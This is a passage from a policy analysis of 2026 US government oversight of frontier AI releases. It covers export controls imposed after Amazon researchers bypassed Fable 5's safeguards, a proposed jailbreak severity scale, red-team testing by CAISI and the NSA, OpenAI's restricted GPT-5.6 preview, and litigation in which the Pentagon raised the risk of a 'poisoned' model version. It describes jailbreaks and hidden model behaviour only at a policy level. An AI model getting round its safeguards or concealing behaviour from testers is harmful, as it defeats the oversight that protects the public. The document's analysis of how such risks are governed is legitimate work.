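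The later verdict comes from Anthropic, which says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that "they are extraordinarily strong". Read literally, this praise also covers the old safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had bypassed and over which Commerce had stopped worldwide sales. CAISI could have thought the safeguards were very strong overall and still wanted this gap closed. If it held that view from the beginning, Commerce's order was harsher than its own technical office's findings required.

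CAISI probably did say something close to this. Anthropic needed the agency's goodwill and was writing on the day the agency's department lifted the controls, so inventing a compliment would have been foolish. But Anthropic was also relaunching a product and had good reason to choose the most flattering words, and outsiders cannot check the context because CAISI has not published the assessment.

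Anthropic says that CAISI tested the safeguards and thought highly of them, but not that CAISI's testers measured the same 99% rate. Resilient Cyber goes beyond this statement when it writes that CAISI independently verified the figure.

The strength of CAISI's endorsement also depends on what access its testers had. In earlier joint work, Anthropic gave government red-teamers direct access to the classifiers' scores, so they could see how suspicious each attempt looked and adjust the next one. Outside attackers can't see these scores, so safeguards that withstand testers who can are probably stronger than ones tested without them. Neither side has said whether CAISI's testers had this access in June.

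The NSA has published no verdict at all.

The main results that remain unpublished are these:

- how often each of the eight comparison models succeeded, and in how many tries;
- the number and variety of attempts behind the 99% figure;
- the rise in false alarms;
- the reasons why the agencies rejected the first changes;
- CAISI's and the NSA's own test results.

The prompts should stay secret, and parts of the NSA's work may have to as well. But an attacker would gain very little from learning that a classifier had stopped, say, 2,985 of 3,000 attempts, and other developers would learn from the same figure what standard they had to meet.

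### The proposed severity scale

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and officials called it a national security threat, but on June 12 they had no agreed measure of severity that could show either side to be wrong. Within about a week, while the controls were still in force, the two sides were working on common benchmarks for future cases, according to Politico's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026). The benchmarks were to cover how far someone had bypassed the safeguards, which capabilities this exposed, and what the practical consequences were. Politico took this work as a sign that the talks were progressing and that both sides now accepted that no model can be completely immune to jailbreaks.

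Alongside those talks, Anthropic drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It borrowed the idea from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic published the early draft in July under the name Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Its levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Evaluators score a jailbreak on four criteria:

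- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A published one gets the full score.

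The evaluator adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Evaluators can raise the provisional level, for instance if no repair is available soon or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another, but they can't lower it. The draft does not specify who decides.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Sean Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the CJS scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces an example of a database attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

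Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell before anyone else would have helped attackers a great deal. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so a jailbroken model that finds it today gives attackers no help, and the jailbreak's score falls to zero.

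This is sensible, since officials care about the harm a jailbreak adds. But jailbreaks of the most capable model will tend to get the highest scores, even if that model has the best safeguards in the industry. And as competitors release comparable models with weak safeguards, everybody's scores fall while the public becomes less safe. If anyone can break Grok 4.5 for under $300, a company could argue that a jailbreak of its own model should score zero if it gives only the help already available from a jailbroken Grok.

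### Scoring Amazon's finding

Amazon's finding is a good test case for the scale. The illustrative scores below are based on the published descriptions and don't come from Anthropic or the government.

| Criterion | Score on Anthropic's evidence | Grounds for a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration | The bypass might also work on flaws that weaker models miss |
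| Breadth | Low, because the technique found some flaws and produced one exploit demonstration | It worked on a number of flaws and may work on other kinds |
| Ease of weaponization | Low, because the researchers needed several manual steps | Someone who already has the instructions may find the steps easy to follow |
| Discoverability | Zero, because Amazon reported the technique privately | Amazon found it within about two days of launch, and officials said five other companies had a workaround too |

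On Anthropic's evidence, the first row alone makes the finding CJS-0, and the other rows don't count. If officials could show even a small capability gain, all four criteria would be added together and the result could rise to CJS-1 or higher. The dispute is therefore almost entirely about whether Fable 5, with its safeguards bypassed, can do anything that Opus 4.8 can't. The public evidence favours Anthropic on the flaws that Amazon tried, but officials could reasonably reach a different score if their own tests used harder flaws.

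Officials could also have raised the level at their discretion. On June 12 no tested fix existed, and the first fix failed the agencies' tests. An official could have called that a jailbreak with no quick remedy, although Anthropic's draft seems meant for weaknesses that take much longer than two weeks to fix.

Using a different scale could change the result more than interpreting the evidence differently. In June, CNAS proposed four criteria: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality and diffusion are close to Anthropic's breadth and discoverability. "Unlocks" measures how dangerous the resulting material is. Here too, material that attackers can already get counts as less serious, but a low score does not end the assessment. "Depth" describes whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or extended automated work.

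A technique that takes several steps scores lower on Anthropic's scale because it demands more effort, but one that keeps working over several steps may score higher on CNAS's because the safeguards failed for longer. An official and a company could therefore agree on every fact about the finding in Amazon's case and still move the score in opposite directions.

CNAS also recommends that CAISI and the NSA run a standing process to reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants and test them on other developers' models. This would have been more useful on June 12 than either scale, because testers with no product to defend would have measured how much capability the jailbreak added. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers who grade jailbreaks of their own models have a reason to understate their severity.

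Even with an accurate score, officials still have to decide how to respond. Anthropic's draft does not set a score at which a government should restrict a model, so Lutnick could have accepted a score of CJS-1 and sent the same letter. CNAS wants stronger responses to greater risks, ranging from a simple patch to identity checks to cutting off public access, but it does not tie these responses to particular scores.

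A CVSS score rates the severity of a software flaw, but it doesn't show whether criminals are using the flaw or whether the affected system matters. Resilient Cyber explains that federal agencies used these scores for years to set patching deadlines, until CISA replaced that approach with one that takes more account of circumstances. The harm from a jailbreak also depends on circumstances. One that works on a customer-service chatbot may do little harm, while the same technique could be disastrous with an AI agent that has access to a company's live systems. In June, officials might usefully have asked whether anyone was using Fable 5 to carry out attacks; none of them has said publicly that anyone was.

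The latest version of the scale is a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, November 10, 2026) reports that the proposal gives jailbreaks CVSS-style ratings based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four criteria. The government's review framework is still secret, so outsiders can't tell whether federal reviewers grade jailbreaks on this scale, another one or none.

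## Agreeing on the terms of release

After testers accept a company's safeguards, someone must still decide who may use the model and on what conditions. Commerce Secretary Lutnick decided this for Anthropic in two letters, sent on June 26 and June 30, 2026. OpenAI received no such letter and settled the release of GPT-5.6 informally with officials during the same weeks. By July 9 the public could use both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. What the companies agreed to in return is much less clear, because OpenAI has not described its concessions and Anthropic's are loosely worded.

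### The letter of June 26

Under the June 12 order, Anthropic's only formal way to serve foreigners was to apply for an individual licence first, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That might suit a firm selling machine tools to one factory abroad, but Fable 5 had far too many users for that approach. Lutnick narrowed the requirement himself on June 26.

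The new letter eased restrictions only on Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, or Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) first reported that the approved group included more than 100 US institutions, among them major companies and government agencies.

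Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 even though it had fewer safeguards. Lutnick started with it because he could list its users by name and officials could check them, which wasn't possible for Fable 5.

The annex also left less room for another dispute like the one in the spring over who could use Mythos, because the new letter lifted the controls only for organisations on the list. But Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", so a power company that built its security work around Mythos 5 could lose access to the model without having done anything wrong.

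Mayer Brown notes that the exemptions did not cover Fable 5. Read literally, the letter allowed foreign engineers at Anthropic to work on Mythos 5 from that Friday, but not on Fable 5, the model that needed the repair.

### Whose consent counted

Commerce could legally act alone. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary export licence applications, but BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, testified that an "is informed" letter doesn't need their formal sign-off, S&P Global reported. Lutnick had imposed the restrictions on his own authority, so he could presumably withdraw them the same way.

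In practice he waited for other departments. The Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree to Fable 5's return on June 27, which gave them something close to a veto, and they had no published deadline for deciding. Like them, Treasury had no formal part in lifting the order, but Axios credits Secretary Bessent, along with Lutnick, with helping to defuse the dispute. A company in this position needs to find out which departments must agree, because the export regulations don't list them.

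### The lifting of controls on June 30

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. He wrote on X that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. The story adds that it was unclear which changes had satisfied Commerce, particularly on access by foreign nationals.

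Commerce had justified the order by the risk that foreign military intelligence would get hold of the models, so it is unclear why foreigners could use Fable 5 again on July 1. The new classifier made the model less useful for hacking but did not identify its users. Officials may have decided that with better safeguards a user's nationality no longer mattered much. Or nationality may have been mainly a legal means of taking the models offline, as Lutnick's reported remark to Amodei on the night of the order suggests.

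Not all of Mythos 5's earlier users regained access. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to the other Glasswing partners, both in the US and abroad. The licence requirement had ended, so the company was apparently seeking the government's agreement when export law no longer required it.

Lutnick's letter of June 30 also recorded Anthropic's agreement to "proactively detect and address security risks" in the models, work diligently with the government on protocols, standards and releases, and report "any malicious activity", according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. To get Mythos and Fable back, Anthropic accepted the second of these commitments for future models as well.

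The letter allows Commerce to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic should "fail to adhere to its commitments", Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Lutnick had mentioned only a change of circumstances in the passages Axios quoted from the June 26 letter. The added condition gave Anthropic's promises some force, although Commerce alone would judge whether the company had kept them.

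Anthropic was in a poor position to ask for better terms. It had recently filed for a public share offering, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) points out that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the offering. The risk that officials might switch off the company's models again could also have obstructed it.

### What Anthropic promised

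On the day the controls ended, Anthropic published a fuller set of commitments. Apart from the technical staff it promised to place with government testers, it offered these things:

- **Early access.** Designated agencies get models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, in time to test both before a broad release.
- **Notice of serious jailbreaks.** Anthropic quickly investigates significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, informs officials, and shares the safeguards it builds in response so that they can test them.
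- **Threat reports.** Officials see the company's threat intelligence reports before publication. Anthropic also takes part in Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws.
- **Computing power.** Anthropic provides "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.
- **A common standard.** The company works with the government and its competitors on a voluntary security and evaluation standard, and contributes tests and tools that agencies can use on any developer's models.

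The promise about threat reports is the easiest for officials to check, because they know whether they received a report before it was published. They can also measure the computing power they receive, but Anthropic promised only a "significant" amount, so it could halve the allocation and still claim to have kept its word. Anthropic also promised "expanded" early access, meaning more than agencies had before, but didn't specify a number of days.

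Notice of jailbreaks is the hardest to verify. If officials hear nothing, they can't tell whether Anthropic found no jailbreaks or found one and considered it insignificant. The severity scale that Anthropic was drafting could help. If the company promised to report every jailbreak at or above a certain level within 24 hours, auditors could at least check that promise against its records.

Some later events were consistent with the promises. For example, the government reportedly reviewed September's new models, and the Frontier Model Forum proposed a way to grade jailbreaks. In December Anthropic disclosed that it had promptly told the government about weaknesses in widely used cryptography. It is unclear how much of this resulted from the June terms, because Anthropic acknowledged that the commitments partly described work already under way.

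Whether the public commitments bind Anthropic depends on what Lutnick meant by "its commitments". A blog post isn't a contract with the government, but if the phrase covers the post as well as the letter, Commerce could restore the controls on the grounds that Anthropic had provided too little computing power. If it covers only the letter, the post is little more than a statement of intent.

The two texts also differ on what Anthropic must report. The letter covers malicious activity, while the post covers significant patterns of misuse. If a teenager asks Fable 5 to help him break into his school's grading system and the classifier blocks him, the letter, taken literally, requires a report and the post doesn't. Officials are unlikely to care about that case, but if a blocked user later carried out a serious attack with another tool, they could accuse Anthropic of breaking its word and Anthropic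 could sincerely deny it.

### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI's case began when the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick, who discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 24, wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

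OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. It had expected it might need to stagger the release, but not that the government would have to approve each customer or that only about 20 companies would get access at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On June 26, the day of the preview, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

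OpenAI described the government's part in choosing customers in three ways. Its announcement, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), referred to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), the company said that it shared names and the government gave feedback. The Information reported that Altman told employees in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Approval gives officials a veto, which sharing names does not. If an official had objected to a customer whom OpenAI wanted to keep, the two sides could have cited different descriptions of the arrangement.

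OpenAI had a clearer idea than Anthropic of how the restriction would end. It said officials knew that it planned a broad launch soon and supported the plan unless the extra testing raised concerns. The company could also use the preview to learn whether its safeguards interfered with customers' normal work.

OpenAI objected publicly while it complied. It wrote in its announcement that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It called the preview a short-term step and the strongest path to wider availability. This was a sensible way to give in, because officials got what they had asked for but could not easily claim afterwards that the industry had welcomed the arrangement. The objection doesn't seem to have slowed the talks.

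CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios on July 7 that the administration had given the company a green light, as *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported the next day. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

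*Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them. They may have been to the safeguards, the launch plan or both. He also said that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". The process was fairly quick, but other developers will have trouble understanding it if they can't learn what OpenAI had to change.

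A White House official then denied that there had been any green light, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope rested entirely with the companies. This agrees with the text of the June 2 order but is hard to reconcile with other officials' statements. Lutnick had written a week earlier that his office had worked to approve Fable 5, and a week later Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the order's pathway.

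The denial also makes it harder for OpenAI to defend the launch if attackers misuse GPT-5.6. The company can point out that CAISI tested the model, but it can't show that the government approved the launch, because the White House has said on the record that it did not.

| | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Amazon's report of a way past Fable 5's safeguards, after launch | Cyber capability that officials compared with Mythos, before launch |
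| Legal force | Export-control order, backed by civil and criminal penalties | Request from two White House offices |
| Days of delay | 14 until the first users regained Mythos 5; 19 until Fable 5 returned | 13 between the preview and the public release |
| Who had access meanwhile | Nobody for two weeks, then more than 100 US institutions, for Mythos 5 only | About 20 companies at first, with more expected a week later |
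| What the company conceded | A stricter classifier, the commitments in Lutnick's letter and the wider public ones | Government approval of customers and "many changes" that Altman did not specify |

The two delays were similar in length but affected customers differently. Anthropic's customers lost a product they had already built into their work, while OpenAI's waited longer for one they had never had. OpenAI also negotiated two weeks after the order against Anthropic had shown what Commerce could do. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order now serves as an implicit threat to every developer. OpenAI calls its cooperation voluntary. The think tank may exaggerate the threat's influence, since the company was already working with officials on the release before June 12, but the order can only have made refusal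 less attractive.

### The request about cryptography

Toward the end of the year, officials reportedly wanted companies to hold back research itself. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

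On December 3, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. The NSA had made the request some weeks earlier, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei's sources also described a request to pause, but it was unclear to him whether all the companies had complied.

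OpenAI had already stopped some of the work. Faisal, citing The Information, writes that in mid-November the company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers not to use its AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography, and warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". OpenAI may have been responding to the NSA, or it may have decided on its own.

Anthropic and OpenAI replied publicly on December 5 in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they would not publish their methods.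 They were also adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

In the statement, the companies do not announce a pause or mention that anyone asked for one, and they come close to arguing against pausing. They defend testing their models' cryptographic abilities on the grounds that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and they cite cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

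Still, the safeguards on internal models could amount to a partial pause, because researchers can't easily continue work on attacks if their company's model refuses to help. The effect depends largely on who is exempt, which the companies have not said. If a small group keeps full access and consults the NSA, the result will be close to what the agency reportedly requested.

This may have been a reasonable compromise. VandeHei reports that one worry among intelligence officials was that China could steal the research. Restricting access to the findings addresses that worry directly, while a pause would not protect results the companies already had. But a pause would prevent new discoveries that someone might steal later, so officials who expected the companies' security to fail had some reason to want one.

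The NSA has since disputed the reports, saying that it isn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). That could be true even if the agency did ask for a pause, because stopping one line of research wouldn't necessarily slow the whole field. But a company that agreed to stop at the agency's request would now find it hard to prove publicly that the agency had asked.

### What to ask for in return

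A developer that receives a request like the one OpenAI got can accept a limited release or launch anyway and see whether Commerce responds with an order. As a rough illustration, suppose a company loses 13 days by accepting, as OpenAI did, and 19 days if it receives an order, as Anthropic did. Launching anyway then loses fewer days on average unless the chance of an order is above about two in three (13 ÷ 19 ≈ 0.68). But a day offline after launch does much more harm than a day's wait before it, and an order also brings the threat of prosecution and a worse relationship with the officials who will review the next model. Accepting is probably right for most companies, provided that the restriction has an end.

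Accepting also disadvantages people outside the talks. The 20 or so companies in OpenAI's preview got a head start on their competitors. Critics cited by Roytburg and Nolan warn that without published criteria or an appeal, the government can decide who reaches the market. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. No such favoritism has been reported about GPT-5.6, but a developer could more easily resist it if officials had agreed beforehand on what makes a partner trustworthy.

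Companies can also offer information in exchange for faster reviews. Anthropic shared a lot in June, including threat reports and details of its safeguards, but its published commitments contain no promise of faster reviews in return. It could have offered agencies the model and its safeguards 30 days before launch if they agreed to send their objections within 20 days, leaving ten days to fix problems.

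What a company reports in this exchange can become the reason for the next restriction. The reported request to pause came after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their progress in cryptography. Under Lutnick's letter, a report of malicious activity might count as a change of circumstances. Officials can't promise to ignore what a company tells them, but they could promise to discuss a reported problem with the company's engineers before imposing controls, except in an emergency. Without such a promise, developers that disclose more run a greater risk of new restrictions.

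Written criteria would help with both kinds of bargain. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has identified the technical features that concern it, the bureau could publish a control in a holding category of its export list, so every developer would know which capabilities worry the government. Anthropic and OpenAI have both pressed for a codified process. Kessler expects more rules on frontier releases, but he told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He has a point, since a threshold may be out of date six months after it is written. A published threshold would also give BIS a firmer basis for restricting models, which a company that doubts the bureau's authority may not want.

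Even so, vague terms have already caused trouble, and more seems likely. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on December 5 Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, called it critical that frontier companies "act responsibly", as they had committed to do in the White House Accord. The accord is a set of voluntary safety commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). A company can think it responsible to continue its cryptography research to give defenders an early warning, while an official can think it responsible to tell the company to stop.

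Anthropic's promise to work "diligently" with the government on future releases could also revive the June argument over whether officials' silence counts as approval. If the company fixed what CAISI and the NSA found and launched without hearing from the Pentagon, an official there who wanted another two weeks could say Anthropic had broken its promise. Lutnick's letter already provides for new controls if Commerce agrees. It would be safer for the terms to specify whether silence counts as approval.

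## Going to court and to Congress

While Anthropic was negotiating with the Commerce Department over Fable 5 in June 2026, it was also suing the government. Since March 9 it had been asking two courts to overturn the Pentagon's decision to label it a "supply chain risk". Because Anthropic was willing to sue, its decision to obey the export order and send engineers instead of lawyers needs an explanation.

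### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The Pentagon seemed happy with Claude. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

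That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, and officials asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that a model used for surveillance might collect far more about Americans than its user intended.

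The Pentagon objected mainly to a company making that decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei on February 24 that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. There was also a practical worry, because Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception, which a military planner would understandably dislike. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a vendor creates uncertainty about operations if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

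Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On March 3 he signed the formal designation, which the government had never before applied to an American company.

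Anthropic could accept losing the Pentagon as a customer, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor. The ban on contractors was much worse. Judge Rita Lin observed that, under the ban, a firm using Claude for its customer-service chatbot could not also be a defence contractor. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures, which the company estimated could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Further talks could have ended the penalties only if one side conceded on the two restrictions, which Anthropic considered part of its reason for existing. Anthropic sued six days after the designation.

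### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had sent two letters citing two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. According to the law firm Jones Walker, a company could contest an action under section 3252 of Title 10, a narrower Pentagon statute from 2011, in an ordinary civil suit, while challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Hickey (2026) writes in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company has 60 days from the notice to file there.

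| | Section 3252 | 2018 supply chain act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | March 26: Lin blocks the designation during the case | April 8: the court refuses to pause the designation but speeds up the case |
| Main ruling | August 27: Anthropic wins on most claims | September 25: the government wins, 2–1 |
| Days from filing to main ruling | 171 | 200 |
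| Result | Designation set aside | Designation in force; Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 |

### The California rulings

Both sides accepted that the Pentagon may stop using Claude whenever it likes, so Lin had to decide whether the government could go further and punish the company. In March she found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, because the Pentagon's own records listed the company's "hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation. She also saw no basis for inferring that a company which openly insists on a contract term might become a saboteur.

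After that ruling, the Pentagon's technology chief said the ban still stood, according to Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* (2026). His claim had some merit because Lin had no power over the second designation.

By August the government had changed its argument. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic replied with evidence that it can't reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and can't see what users type. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might later supply a "poisoned" new version.

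Lin answered that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before using it, and that nothing in the record explained why those tests would miss a problem. That answer is a little too confident about testing, which can't rule out behaviour that a developer has hidden well. But the same worry applies to any vendor's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI systems whose workings nobody fully understands. The only remaining concern specific to Anthropic was distrust, which Lin found came mostly from the company's public criticism.

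The day after the designation became final, Michael emailed Anthropic that he thought the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. The email was the evidence most awkward for the government, because officials don't usually pursue a contract with a company they believe will sabotage their weapons.

Lin therefore ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, and that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from having unrelated dealings with the company. She rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his powers. Her ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic.

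### The D.C. Circuit rulings

The appeals court was more deferential to the government from the start. In April it refused to pause the second designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, government lawyer Sharon Swingle argued that the Pentagon faced a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that a department that distrusts a vendor can simply stop doing business with it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of the judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, suggested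 that AI's unpredictability might be enough to justify the designation. The third, Karen Henderson, called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", Whitford (2026) reported.

The judges divided the same way on September 25. The 2018 act defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product in order to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that the whole list described hostile acts. The majority held that "manipulate" requires no bad motive and that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It didn't matter to the majority that Anthropic had no remote off switch, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon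 can't keep using an old one forever.

Anthropic lost on procedure too, although the Pentagon had given it no chance to respond before the designation. The department sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic answered, and Hegseth turned down the company's request for reconsideration on June 3. The majority held that any error had become harmless. An agency can apparently take a skipped step later, during the lawsuit, so it is risky for a company to build its case on such a mistake.

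Henderson thought words like "sabotage" and "maliciously" limited the rest of the list to subversive and deceptive acts, which would exclude a contractor that states its restrictions openly. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to Hegseth's demands and becoming a national security threat. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, agrees with her and argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turned a defence against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers.

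Henderson seems to have the better reading of the statute. Under the majority's reading, almost any vendor that trains a model to refuse certain requests is "manipulating" it so as to deny a function, and every serious AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. In June, Commerce wanted Fable 5 to refuse more, while the Pentagon argued in court that a supplier's control over what its model does was a security risk. The two positions can coexist because Anthropic sells the military a separate version of Claude, but a company with only one model would have trouble satisfying both departments.

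The two courts' conclusions conflict less than the results suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2011 law. Their views on free speech are harder to reconcile, because Lin found retaliation while the majority found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. This may be partly because Lin was also reviewing Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Those measures are difficult to explain as responses to a contract dispute, whereas excluding Claude from the Pentagon's own systems is a much more natural response.

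On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). But three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts refuse most such requests. For now, the Pentagon and its contractors can't use Claude in the department's systems, and Lin's ruling protects the rest of Anthropic's business with the government.

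### Why Anthropic did not sue over the export order

Anthropic complied with the June 12 order the same evening and then negotiated an end to it. We can only infer why, but it had a strong legal reason to do so.

Most challenges to a federal agency rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside decisions that are arbitrary or contrary to law. Lin used it against the Pentagon. But the Export Control Reform Act, at 50 U.S.C. § 4821, exempts Commerce's functions under that act from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. So Anthropic could not simply have argued that the order was arbitrary or inadequately explained. Commerce's regulations allow an internal appeal, but it goes to the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, who had been on some of the June 12 calls, and it doesn't normally suspend the order.

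Two kinds of lawsuit remain possible. In the first, a company claims that Commerce acted entirely outside its powers, but the legal test is very hard to meet. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that Commerce had no authority to put it on an export blacklist over human rights. The D.C. Circuit required the company to show that the department had plainly violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, and refused to block the listing. A judge could have accepted the objections to treating a chatbot as an export and still found the statute too unclear to meet that test.

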